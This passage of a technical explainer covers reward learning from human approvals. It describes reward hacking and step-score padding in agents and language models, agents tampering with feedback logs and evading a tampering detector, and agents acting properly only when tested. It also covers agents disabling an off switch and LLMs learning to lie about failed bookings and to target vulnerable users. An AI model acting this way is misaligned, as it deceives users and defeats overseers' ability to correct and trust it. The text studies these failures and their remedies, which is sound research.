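| 0.2 | 2.55 | 19.78 | 1.31 | 2.55 | −1 |
| 1 | 16.76 | 18.88 | 2.10 | 16.76 | −1 |

At a β of about 0.13, the agent switches directly from the best possible behavior to the worst. Raising M without limit lowers this switching point only to about 0.07, and reducing ε toward 0 lowers it only to 0.05. Doing both can make it arbitrarily small. This is the paper's Theorem 1. For any fixed minimum degree of conflation, however slight, an agent that maximizes r̂ averages −1 once M is large enough and ε is small enough.

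Marklund and colleagues also describe a simpler error, in which r̂ is correct everywhere except in the middle state, where it is M/20. With M = 20, that is a reward of 1. At ε = 1/15, this is slightly too low to make the agent stay there, because always moving would average 21/17, or about 1.24. Staying would be better if the middle state's reward were above 1.25 at the same ε, or if it were 1 and ε were below 1/19.

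### How choices produce the error

A standard way of learning rewards can produce the mixture without anyone specifying it. Suppose a person compares two single steps that start in the same state and end in different ones. The person judges by bootstrapped return, scoring each step as the starting state's reward plus the value of the state it reaches. The learner instead models the person as adding up the rewards of the states shown. The starting state's reward cancels because both steps share it. The person's choice therefore depends on the difference in V∗ between the two end states, which the learner fits as a difference in r̂.

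With unlimited data of this kind, r̂ equals V∗ plus a constant (Theorem 2), provided the comparisons link all the states, directly or through a chain. This is full conflation (β = 1).

Theorem 3 applies this to the three-state example. For any ε between 0 and 1, an agent that maximizes the learned reward averages −1 whenever M is above (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²). At ε = 1/15, that bound is about 1.08. The goal is worth pursuing only if M is above 1, so at this ε the method fails in almost every case where the goal is worth pursuing. The theorem assumes that the person already knows the true value of every state, so better foresight would not help. Marklund and colleagues add that judging longer stretches of behavior would give the learner a blend of reward and value instead of pure value, which they expect would also cause severe misalignment.

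### From comparisons to approvals

Judging a single action can lead to the same error, even though it involves no comparison. Suppose the overseer gives each action a graded approval equal to V∗(s′), the value of the state it leads to, and the learner treats that approval as a reward. Over a long run, the states the agent arrives in are the same as the states it acts from, shifted by one step. The average approval is therefore the average of V∗ over the states visited, as if V∗ were a state reward. If the approval also includes the reward of the current state, the result is an equal mixture of that reward and V∗, and its β of 0.5 is still far above the switching point.

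The approvals themselves are sound. In the middle state, moving gets 18.88 and staying gets 16.76, so an agent with γ = 0 moves on. An agent that propagates the approvals compares a single reward of 18.88, followed by a long wait, with 16.76 at every step, so it stays once γ is above about 0.11.

Yes-or-no verdicts make the problem worse. Suppose the overseer approves any step that ends in the middle or goal state and rejects any that ends in the common state. An agent that stays in the middle state gets approval at every step, while one that always moves gets two approvals and 15 rejections every 17 steps. Scoring approval as 0 and rejection as −1 still favors staying, which averages 0 per step, over moving, which averages −0.88. Even at γ = 0, the agent has no reason to leave the middle state, since the overseer approves both staying and moving on.

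### Why an advantage is safe and a state value is not

These results seem to conflict with the theorem that an exact optimal advantage can serve as a reward without changing the best policy. Both scores contain foresight, but an advantage subtracts the value the agent already had. In this setting it is

A∗(s,a) = r(s) − r∗ + Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V∗(s′) − V∗(s)

When the agent stays in the middle state, the two values are both 16.76 and cancel. That leaves the penalty for the step and the average reward the agent gives up, −1 − 1.12 = −2.12.

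| State and action | Value of next state, on average | Optimal advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Common, stay | 0 | −1.12 |
| Common, move | 1.12 | 0 |
| Middle, stay | 16.76 | −2.12 |
| Middle, move | 18.88 | 0 |
| Goal, either action | 0 | 0 |

Within each state, the gap between the two actions is the same in both columns, so an agent that looks only one step ahead makes the same choices with either score. For the same reason, a person's comparisons of actions from the same state give no evidence about which score is right. The columns differ only in how they score states relative to each other, which matters only to an agent that adds up scores over time. With state values, 17 steps in the middle state add up to 285, compared with about 36 for a full trip through all three states. With advantages, the same 17 steps add up to −36, and the full trip averages zero.

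A learner that can assign rewards only to states, as in Theorem 2, cannot represent an advantage. For example, entering the middle state is progress and staying there is not, but both steps earn the same reward because they end in the same state.

*AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction when scoring the steps of language-model agents, between "promise", the chance of eventual success, and "progress", the change in that chance. If an agent has to log in before posting a comment, it makes progress by leaving the page where the comment will go. When the scores are used to choose among candidate next steps, even a pure promise score cannot reward lingering, because the search ranks the candidates and does not add up their scores.

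The protection that advantages give depends on the overseer's beliefs. Marklund and Van Roy prove that when those beliefs are correct, using advantages as rewards preserves the ranking of all policies, not just the best one, even if the advantages are measured against a policy that is not optimal. But suppose an overseer believes, as one does in their simulation, that a robot can leave a grid on the left and reappear on the right, next to the treasure it should reach. At the left edge, moving left then looks like the best action and gets an advantage of 0. The real robot hits the wall and stays where it is, and it can repeat the move forever without penalty because the advantage subtracts the value of its position but adds the value of a place it never reaches. Errors in learning can also bring lingering back, as in the grid worlds where Knox and colleagues found loops with positive total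 reward.

### Where the error is most harmful

Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make an environment sensitive to conflation:

1. Some states have a high reward, but the agent cannot visit them often.
2. Some states have a high value and the agent can visit them often, but their reward is well below average.

In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb a ladder to get a key and complete the level. Completing the level ends the game, but the player can stand on the ladder indefinitely. Agents that Ibarz and colleagues trained in 2018 with a learned reward stayed on the top rung. A video of one agent shows that its learned reward is high as it climbs. In *Private Eye*, the agent moved back and forth below a window where a suspect was hiding. It sometimes jumped and missed, which suggests that the learned reward also rewarded near misses. Marklund and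 colleagues treat rewarding near misses as a separate problem.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports a similar failure in a small grid world where an agent should water every tomato. A reward function learned from preferences rewarded the agent each time it entered a square with a tomato, although only the first visit waters the plant. The agent stayed on one such square. The paper's own method, which uses feedback to repair a reward function, did not show this failure.

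Marklund and colleagues' other two examples are hypothetical. In one, an AI therapist treats patients who compulsively wash their hands or check locks. Human therapists ask such patients to resist the urge for a minute, then for longer. A reward function learned from therapists' transcripts may give reward for each short success. A cured patient leaves and brings no further reward, so the AI could collect more by repeating one-minute exercises forever.

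In the last example, the person wants the agent to shut down. Steps toward shutdown are useful, so a learner that conflates reward and value rewards the agent for taking them, and the agent stays on to keep taking them. The usual argument is that AI systems might resist shutdown because staying on helps with almost any other goal. This agent would instead resist because it had learned to value preparing for shutdown.

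Theorem 1 covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues leave a general version to future work. They also expect rewards learned in practice to differ from the exact mixture in their definition. The games therefore support the mechanism but do not show how much conflation a practical system can tolerate.

### Separating goals from forecasts

Verdicts on single actions do not contain enough information for the most direct remedy, which is to learn r and V separately with the bootstrapped-return model and then have the agent pursue only r. Suppose each action has one certain result and the verdict reflects r(s,a) + V(s′). If the learner raises the value of having a finished draft by 5 and lowers the reward of every action that leads there by 5, none of its predictions change. The verdicts therefore do not determine whether the draft is worth having for its own sake or only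 for what follows.

Judgments of two-step stretches of behavior remove this ambiguity. When the assistant passes through the finished-draft state to reach another state, V counts only for the final state, so nothing offsets the first action's lower reward. A designer who wants to separate goals from forecasts therefore has to ask for judgments of more than one action at a time.

The choice of stretches also affects how quickly r is learned. In Marklund and Van Roy's simulations, learning r took much longer when differences in value were large. Comparing stretches that end in the same state sped it up, because the final values cancel. In the three-state example, the designer could show one agent going straight from the middle state to the goal and another waiting a step first. Both end at the goal, so a preference for the first is evidence that waiting lowers the total reward. Even so, Marklund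 and colleagues doubt that a learner can separate reward from value perfectly, and in a sensitive environment a small remainder of value in r̂ may be enough to trap the agent.

### Paying for changes in value

A designer can instead keep the forecasts and reward only changes in them. This requires estimating the state's value both before and after the action, and adding a separate reward for reaching the goal. In the three-state example, V(s′) − V(s) averages 0 over a long run whether the agent stays in the middle state or keeps moving, so this difference alone gives the agent no reason to finish.

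The change must also include losses. Marklund and colleagues describe a simulated cyclist from 1998 that earned reward for getting closer to its goal but lost none for moving away. It learned to circle the goal at varying distances without ever reaching it.

Discounting adds a further complication, which *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) addresses for robots that handle objects. A score Φ measures progress from 0 to 1. If the reward is simply the increase in progress, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), a robot that reaches 0.8 in one step and then stops keeps a return of 0.8. With the potential-based form, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), and γ = 0.99, the same robot gets 0.792 at first and then loses 0.008 at every step, for a discounted total of 0. The paper adds this potential-based term to a reward of 1 for completing the task.

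*Fiatlux* (2026), a benchmark in which a simulated humanoid climbs a ladder and changes a light bulb, also rewards changes in progress. It gives the bonus for inserting the new bulb only once. The bulb stays in place after that, so a bonus at every step would reward the robot for standing there until time ran out.

Language models that write out their reasoning can exploit step scores too. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) found in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* that a model rewarded with the full score of every step padded its math solutions with pointless steps. One of their fixes uses the difference between the scores of adjacent steps as the reward, which keeps the total reward bounded however long the solution is.

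### Asking the overseer

In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) suggests that an agent should keep learning about the reward while it acts, and ask before doing something risky. For example, before granting King Midas's wish to turn everything he touched into gold, the genie could have asked whether he meant food too. In the three-state example, the agent could ask whether the overseer would be content for it to stay in the middle state forever.

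The agent needs a reason to ask, however. Under the conditions of Theorem 2, the wrong reward function predicts the person's choices perfectly, so the agent will find no prediction errors that would prompt a question. A designer would have to make the agent consider from the start that the person might value a state only for what comes next.

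## Adding approvals up, multiplying them or taking the worst

The office assistant keeps a finished draft open, or goes around a loop of needless revisions, because approvals add up. But bootstrapping also works with other ways of combining approvals, as long as the agent can calculate the value of a state from the verdict on its next action and the value of the state that follows. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that this works for the minimum and maximum of a series of rewards as well as for their sum, and adapts Q-learning and other standard algorithms to match.

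Let p be the approval model's probability that the overseer will approve the next action. If every action has one certain result, three possible backup rules are:

| Rule | Value of a state | Value once the task ends | What the number means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | V(s) = p + γV(s′) | 0 | Expected number of approvals still to come, discounted |
| Product | V(s) = p × V(s′) | 1 | Probability that the overseer rejects nothing from here on |
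| Minimum | V(s) = min(p, V(s′)) | 1 | Approval probability of the most doubtful step still to come |

### Two plans for the same report

Suppose the assistant can prepare a report in two ways. Plan 1 has nine routine steps, each with an approval probability of 0.99, and one step that opens the restricted payroll archive, with an approval probability of 0.05. Plan 2 uses last month's summary and has ten steps, each with an approval probability of 0.85 because the overseer may object to old figures. In the last column, Plan 2 has a needless eleventh step with an approval probability of 0.6.

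| Rule | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Plan 2 with a needless step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum (γ = 1) | 8.96 | 8.50 | 9.10 |
| Product | 0.046 | 0.197 | 0.118 |
| Minimum | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

With the sum, the nine routine approvals outweigh the near-certain rejection, so the assistant opens the archive. Discounting at γ = 0.9 prevents this only if opening the archive is the first step. With the product or the minimum, the assistant chooses Plan 2.

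The sum also rewards length. The needless step lifts Plan 2 above Plan 1, although the overseer might well reject that step. Under the product and the minimum, the step lowers the plan's score. If the overseer were instead 99% likely to approve it, the product would fall by 1% and the minimum would not change. An agent that uses the minimum therefore gains nothing by padding its work with such steps, but has no reason to avoid them.

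The product and the minimum can give very different numbers for the same plan, and the right one depends on the source of the approval model's uncertainty. If the overseer's ten verdicts on Plan 2 are independent, the chance of no rejection is the product, 0.197. But if the only doubt is whether the overseer accepts old figures, all ten verdicts will be the same, and the chance is the minimum, 0.85. The minimum is an upper limit on the chance of no rejection, and the product is exact only if each p is conditional on the earlier verdicts.

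A designer can multiply the steps' probabilities using software written to add rewards. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes rewarding each step of a solution with the logarithm of the probability that the step is correct. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so Plan 1 scores −3.09 and Plan 2 scores −1.63. No step can score above 0, which also rules out positive circuits.

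### When results are uncertain

If actions have uncertain results, the product rule still works once the agent averages over the possible next states, but the minimum rule can give the wrong value. Suppose the first action has an approval probability of 0.5 and the second is certain to be approved. After that, the lowest remaining probability is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1. The state after the first action has a value of 0.5, the average of the two, so the minimum rule values the first action at min(0.5, 0.5) = 0.5. But the lowest probability over the whole run is 0.5 half the time and 0.1 the other half, which averages 0.3.

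Wang, Bowden and colleagues (2026) prove in *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* that the error from one such backup is no larger than the typical spread of the future minimum. They use the rule to judge how close a robot is to finishing a task, where low values are good, so the error makes their estimates cautious. With approvals, high values are good, so the same error makes the estimates too optimistic.

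The best choice can also depend on the past. *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that an agent maximizing the expected minimum in a random environment may need to remember its earlier rewards. For example, an agent might have to choose between a safe action that scores 0.5 and a gamble that scores 0.9 or 0.3 with equal odds. If every earlier action was certain to be approved, the gamble is better, with an expected minimum of 0.6. If the lowest earlier score was 0.5, the minimum can't rise above 0.5 even when the gamble scores 0.9, so the gamble averages only 0.4 and the safe action is better.

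### Safety critics

A *safety critic* is a value function that estimates the chance of a future failure. It learns from yes-or-no labels, such as whether a robot has fallen over. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, train theirs with this Bellman equation, averaged over the possible next states and actions:

Q_safe(s,a) = f + (1 − f) γ Q_safe(s′,a′)

Here f is 1 if the current state is a failure and 0 otherwise. The first failure ends the calculation, so a second one adds nothing. At γ = 1, the chance of avoiding failure, 1 − Q_safe, follows the product rule.

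The agent first practices where failures do little harm. On a new task, it considers only actions whose risk, Q_safe, is below a threshold, and chooses among them by the task's own reward. If no action qualifies, it takes the one with the lowest risk. Keeping risk separate from reward matters for approvals because it prevents later approvals from making up for a forbidden act.

In one test, an agent with random noise in its movements had to reach a goal beyond two lava pits. With a threshold of 0.05 it walked around the pits, and with a threshold of 0.2 it took the narrow bridge between them. A simulated four-legged robot learning to walk faster fell about 5% of the time, about a third as often as an ordinary learner. Srinivasan and colleagues also prove that the agent stays within its threshold while learning, but they assume that the critic is accurate and that every safe state has a safe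 action. The second assumption is similar to the zero-maximum theorem's condition that every state has an approved action.

A critic trained on a reckless agent's behavior can become too pessimistic, because it rates careful actions as dangerous when reckless ones followed them in training. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train the critic on the behavior of an agent that already obeys the critic's limits.

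*Recovery RL* (2020) uses two policies. One pursues the task, and the other takes over and steers the agent to safety when a violation becomes likely. In simulations, its ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times higher than that of earlier methods.

Recent systems keep this division and address its weak points:

- In *SEVI* (2026), which trains real robots, the recovery policy also takes over when the critic is too uncertain about an action.
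- *SafeExplorer* (2026) steers the main policy toward places where recovery is likely to work. For a simulated robot with an unreliable recovery policy, 91.3% of recoveries succeeded, compared with 70.4% without this steering.
- *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes safety filters that use the minimum rule. A classifier trained on failure labels scores how safe each state is, and the value of a state is the worst score on the safest route from it.
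- *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) applies a safety value to language models. It blocks any next word fragment whose value is below a threshold, and the paper proves that this cannot make the output less safe on average.

Discounting makes these critics underestimate distant failures. At γ = 0.9, a failure that is certain to happen 16 steps later counts as a risk of only 0.185, so a threshold of 0.2 lets the action through. *FAITH* (2026), which trains a safety filter for robots with complex bodies, notes that a discounted safety value can differ from the true one.

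Discounting also affects the choice when every option leads to a rejection. In the earlier dead-end example, telling a client about a mistake leads to rejections from the next step on, while hiding it leads to one immediately. If each rejection counts as a failure, telling the client has a risk of γ and hiding the mistake has a risk of 1, so the assistant now tells the client. But it also accepts the noon deadline that it cannot meet, because those rejections come later too.

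### Step scores for language models

The most direct evidence on summing comes from language models. A *process reward model* scores each step of a written solution. Developers found these models useful for picking the best of several finished answers, but training a language model on the scores worked much less well, because it learned to exploit them.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Summation* that adding up step scores lets a model raise its score by discussing a problem without ever solving it. They trained a scorer on PRM800K, a set of solutions in which people had marked whether each step was correct. They then used the scorer to train three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 competition-style math problems. In one solution that shows how the problem begins, the first three steps discuss how to approach the question and some later steps contain errors. With summed scores,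 training made the opening steps more likely and the faulty ones less likely.

Their remedy, PURE, gives each step up to and including the worst one a return equal to the worst score. Steps after the worst one get 0. In practice, PURE multiplies each score r by a weight and then adds the results as usual:

weight of step i = exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

When the temperature T is small, almost all the weight falls on the lowest score. At T = 0.1, the value PURE used, Plan 1 from the office example would get 0.051 and Plan 2 would get 0.85. A solution's return stays within the range of a single score, however long the solution is. In the example solution, PURE made every step less likely, with the largest decrease at the first wrong step.

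With summed scores, training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25. By step 80, average accuracy on five math benchmarks had dropped to about 30%, below the 39.5% the model had before training. Checking some final answers as well did not prevent the collapse. The minimum produced these averages, taken from the best saved version of each model:

| Model | Before training | Minimum of step scores | Final answers checked, no step scores | Minimum, with answers checked for 10% of problems |
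|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 49.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |

Models trained on step scores also needed about 30% as many training steps as models trained only on final answers to reach the same accuracy.

However, the minimum only delayed the gaming. At training step 270, the model trained only on step scores began to give empty answers or irrelevant ones such as "Thank you." The scorer rated these answers highly because it scores each step with no information about whether anything follows. An answer with almost no content also has no weak step to lower the minimum. Cheng and colleagues saw this problem in all their runs that used step scores alone, and checking 10% of the answers greatly reduced it.

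Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, reused the PURE code with new scorers. With a scorer trained on human labels, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was gaming the scores within 50 training steps, far sooner than in the original experiments. Another scorer was trained without labels, using the probabilities a language model assigns to "correct" and "incorrect" after each reasoning step. With this scorer, both Qwen2.5-Math models finished training without signs of gaming, but Qwen2.5-7B did not. All these runs used the minimum, so the scorer must matter a great deal too. Gadetsky and colleagues did not test the sum, so the evidence that it does worse still comes mainly from the PURE paper.

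### Step scores for agents that use tools

Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained a Qwen3.5-9B agent to edit movie trailers. The agent inspects footage, calls editing tools and submits a result, which gets a score from 0 to 1. In some runs, a second language model also scored every turn. These are the averages on films the agent had not seen in training:

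| Training signal | Tool calls per run | Runs cut off before finishing | Score of final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final result only | 52 | 0.3% | 0.413 |
| Final result and turn scores | 166 | 44.1% | 0.334 |
| Same, with turn scores phased out | 100 | 6.2% | 0.447 |

With turn scores throughout, the agent kept gathering evidence and often ran out of time before submitting anything. Its turn scores kept rising while its results got worse. Summing scores over later turns encourages similar padding, but Zhao and colleagues compared each turn's score with those of other attempts at the same point and used the difference to reinforce that turn alone. Removing the sum is therefore not enough to prevent padding if the judge gives high scores to each extra inspection and ignores the time it takes.

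The turn scores were still useful early in training. Phasing them out between updates 20 and 30 of the 50 gave the best overall result. Most of the gain came on the longest type of task, adding sound and transitions, where the score was 0.293, compared with 0.201 when training used only final results.

*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) deals with padding by making some scores never positive. Its judge rewards agents for repeatedly fixing and retesting their work, which an agent could exploit by running the same test again and again. Automatic checks therefore give each tool call −1 if it matches a known trick of this kind and 0 otherwise. Extra steps earn nothing from these checks, just as they earn nothing when approval scores 0 and rejection −1.

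### What caution costs

Multiplying approval probabilities gives long tasks low values even when every step is fine. A report that takes 100 steps, each with an approval probability of 0.99, has a value of 0.37. If the overseer would approve declining the request with a probability of 0.4, the assistant declines. Taking the minimum avoids this, since the report then has a value of 0.99. But under either rule, an assistant that can end a task without taking any judged action can get a value of 1, the highest possible, by doing so. The overseer therefore has to judge refusals too, or the assistant needs a separate reward for getting work done.

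Even with a separate reward, a cautious agent can perform poorly. When Srinivasan and colleagues' agent found no safe action, it typically steadied the robot and earned little reward for the rest of the episode. On a task of turning a cube in a robot hand, it dropped the cube least often but performed worse than the ordinary learner. Tang and colleagues saw an extreme case when they penalized variation in a simulated moon lander's rewards. Landing earns a large reward and crashing a large penalty, so the lander stayed in the air until the mission ended.

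Mistaken rejections are another problem. Suppose an approval model wrongly gives one good step in 20 a score near 0, independently of the others. A good 10-step plan then has a 40% chance of containing such a step, and a 50-step plan has a 92% chance. A single mistake lowers the sum by only about one point, but it is enough to rule out the plan under the product or the minimum.

A rule that takes the worst verdict would often penalize the wrong step, because judges often misidentify where an agent's run went wrong. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) took failed runs and restarted the agent many times from just before and just after the step that a judge had blamed. In about two thirds of cases, the chance of success did not fall at that step. The judges tended to mark the point where a wrong idea appeared in the agent's words or actions, but the chance of success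 had usually dropped earlier.

The minimum also gives the agent less to learn from. If a plan has two steps at 0.05, fixing one leaves the minimum at 0.05, so the agent sees no improvement until it fixes both. Each fix raises the sum by almost 1. The first fix multiplies the product by about 20, but the product is still below 0.05.

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, ran into a related problem when they trained step scorers using only the correctness of final answers. They assumed that a solution is correct only if every step is. When they judged each solution strictly by its worst point, the scorer learned to give a useful verdict only at the end and ignored everything before. They then used a weighted average that favors the worst points but gives every point some weight. If the average favors the worst points too strongly, one error gets all the blame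 for a failure and the scorer learns little from the others, but if it favors them too weakly, correct steps in failed solutions share the blame. In a test, a Qwen3-4B scorer trained with the best setting located errors almost as well as a scorer trained on human labels for every step.

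## Actions that shape later approvals

Taking the product or the minimum of the verdicts stops an agent from gaining by adding needless steps. But under any of these rules, an agent that values later verdicts can still gain by changing them, even when the scoring has no errors and the task has no loops.

The office assistant could influence its approvals in four ways:

| Kind of influence | Example | Effect on the verdicts |
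|---|---|---|
| Choosing easily approved situations | Accepting routine reports and turning away difficult ones | They are accurate but cover only easy work |
| Avoiding judgment | Doing doubtful work while the overseer is away | They are missing where the work is most likely to be bad |
| Corrupting the feedback channel | Changing the log from which the training program reads verdicts | They differ from what the overseer decided |
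| Influencing the person | Convincing the overseer that old figures are good enough | They are sincere, but the assistant has shaped them |

When an assistant values future scores, even a weak influence on its overseer can be worthwhile. Suppose ordinary work scores +1, and an action that influences the overseer scores −1 but raises every later score by x. The assistant gives up 2 points now and gains γx/(1 − γ) later, where γ is the discount factor. Influencing the overseer never increases the total discounted score at γ = 0, but it does at γ = 0.9 if x is above about 0.22, and at γ = 0.99 if x is above about 0.02.

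A short-sighted agent can still gain from an action that changes the verdict on that action. For example, the assistant might alter the log before the training program reads the latest entry.

### Judging one action and carrying out another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes a remedy for this remaining problem. The method sets γ to 0 and relies on the overseer to consider long-term effects. At each step, it draws two actions independently from the policy. The agent carries out one, a, and the overseer judges the other, k, called the query. Training then makes the query more or less likely, depending on the verdict.

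Let δ(s,k) be the overseer's true score for the query. Carrying out a leads to a state s′, where tampering may add an amount c(s′) to whatever score the overseer gives. The policy's adjustable numbers then change by

Δθ = α [ δ(s,k) + c(s′) ] ∇π(k|s) / π(k|s)

This is COACH's update, applied to the query and with the tampering included. A short derivation shows that the tampering has no effect on average:

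1. The δ part of the update is what the agent would learn from uncorrupted approval.
2. The c part is the average of c(s′) × ∇π(k|s)/π(k|s). Since s′ depends on a, and the method draws a and k independently, this equals the average of c(s′) times the average of ∇π(k|s)/π(k|s).
3. The average of ∇π(k|s)/π(k|s) is Σₖ π(k|s) × ∇π(k|s)/π(k|s) = ∇ Σₖ π(k|s). The probabilities always add up to 1, so this is 0.

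The second step fails if the overseer judges the executed action instead, because c(s′) is large exactly when the judged action tampers.

Suppose an honest action has a true score of 1, while a tampering action has a true score of 0 but adds 10 to the recorded score. The agent picks each half the time. With ordinary approval training, honesty receives a score of 1 and tampering receives 10. With decoupling, the agent tampers half the time whichever action it asks about, so the average scores are 6 for honesty and 5 for tampering, which preserves the true difference of 1.

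A Q-learning version needs a further correction. Whenever the policy shifts toward tampering during training, the agent both tampers and asks about tampering more often, so high scores again coincide with those queries. Uesato and colleagues offset this by making larger updates for actions that the agent rarely asks about. They ran the two-action example 100 times for each method. The agent favored the honest action at least four-fifths of the time in 98% of runs with the correction, 15% without it, and none with ordinary approval training.

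In their main experiment, an agent collected apples in a 3D game. The agent received feedback as the distance between two blocks, which it could move. The approvals came from a network that had learned the value of each action from the true rewards and was not designed to punish tampering.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
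| Same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards delivered without the blocks | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row suggests that agents disturb the blocks in about 6% of episodes even when they have nothing to gain. The one-step approval agents tampered when they came across a block, but did not go looking for one. Decoupling removed much of the tampering that remained. The drop from 78% to 18% or 26% is weaker evidence about foresight, because the agents with the lower rates also learned from approvals instead of rewards.

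The detector row shows that a good test can fail once an agent trains against it. The detector caught every case of tampering by an agent that trained without it. The agent that trained with it eventually found a way to tamper that the detector missed, and evaded detection in 46% of episodes.

The proof assumes that tampering changes the score of every possible query by the same amount, but persuasion often changes only some scores. For example, if the assistant convinces the overseer that old figures are good enough, only queries about using old figures score higher. Uesato and colleagues call such actions "self-aggrandizing". They suspect that decoupling may still work if the agent rarely takes them, but have not proved it. The overseer must also judge accurately, which is harder for actions whose results nobody sees.

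Decoupling is also hard to combine with propagation. The queried action usually isn't executed, so, like the overridden actions in PVP, it has no next state from which to bootstrap. If the agent instead credits the executed action with later verdicts, that action can again gain by corrupting them. A designer could train an approval model on decoupled verdicts, then have the agent plan against a fixed copy of it. The plan could not change the model's scores, but it could still steer toward situations that the model scores highly.

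### When the overseer blocks or replaces actions

Some overseers also stop actions or substitute their own, and the agent can influence these interventions too. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) adds a rule for them to the usual model of reinforcement learning and calls the result a *modified-action Markov decision process*. The rule, P_A(a|π,s), gives the probability that action a goes ahead in state s when the agent's policy is π. Because it can depend on the whole policy, it also covers an overseer who tests the agent in a simulation before letting it act.

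In this model, an override carries no penalty of its own, because the reward and the next state depend only on the action that is carried out. Whether the agent learns to work around the overseer depends on which next action the algorithm uses to calculate values.

| Algorithm | Next action used in the update | Response to overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The one with the highest value, even if the overseer would block it | Ignores them |
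| Virtual Sarsa | One drawn from the agent's own policy | Ignores them |
| Empirical Sarsa | The one that actually goes ahead | Avoids states where later overrides would cost it reward |
| Evolution strategies | None, because they compare the total rewards of whole policies | Work around overrides in any way that raises reward |

Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa learn the policy that would be best if nobody intervened. The proof requires every action to be carried out repeatedly in every state. An overseer who always stops the assistant from opening the payroll archive breaks this condition, because the assistant never learns what happens after the archive is opened.

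In one experiment, the agent chose between a simulated task and a real one. In each, it could complete the task properly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Proper completion earned 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the flaw earned 1 more in each. If the agent chose the real task, a supervisor first checked what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the real task and the agent received a reward of −3.

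Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its runs:

- Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa chose the real task, tried to exploit the flaw and got caught.
- Empirical Sarsa chose the simulation, where nobody intervened, and exploited the flaw there.
- Evolution strategies produced an agent that behaved properly in the simulation and exploited the flaw in the real task.

The evolved agent earned the most reward and was the most dangerous. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable, because the overseer can tell from their failures that something is wrong with the reward.

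In a test with an off switch, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, while the other two algorithms learned to disable it. Ignoring modifications was a disadvantage in another test, where a bottle of whisky gave a small reward but made the agent's later movements erratic. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank the whisky, and the other two avoided it. A designer can make Q-learning avoid it by recording the movement the agent intended, so that the erratic result counts as part of the environment.

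Q-learning loses this indifference to overrides when they affect the reward, as they do in RLIF. *Discovering Agents* (2022), which analyzes the same problem with causal diagrams, also notes that agents that ignore how overrides work generally earn less reward than they could. A designer who keeps whichever agents earn the most reward may therefore end up with agents that work around the overseer.

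### Simulated users who reward the wrong things

Language models can influence the person directly, because their actions are messages to that person. Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), using a small safety-trained model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Other language models played the users and rated the conversations. The researchers repeatedly trained the model on the best-rated conversations, labeled thumbs up, and the worst-rated ones, labeled thumbs down.

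| Conversation | What simulated users rated highly | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Personal problems | Support for a harmful wish | To encourage the wish |
| Bookings that fail | Not hearing about the failure | To claim success, or to steer the user away from booking |
| Advice about a risky choice | The conversation after a harmful choice turned out to be enjoyable | To leave out the drawbacks, so that users chose it more often |
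| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly with any view |

The advice conversations come closest to propagated approval because the model's message changed what the user did, and the user's experience then raised later ratings. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setup was unrealistic. The conversations about personal problems and politics had only one turn, so gaming those ratings required no foresight. Training over as many as ten steps was unstable and did not significantly increase harmful behavior, so the study provides little evidence about what a good long-term learner would do.

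The researchers also varied how many users in the personal-problem conversations would reward harmful support. When only 2% would, the model learned to recognize them from clues in their background, encouraged harm with them, and treated everyone else properly. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language were no different from the original model's.

Two defenses had limited success. Mixing in safety training data did little to reduce the harmful encouragement, even when it made up 75% of the training data, but it improved the model's scores on those standard tests. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of making them, which is harder to detect. Harmful behavior also increased in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion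 parameters, so the effect was not limited to one small model.

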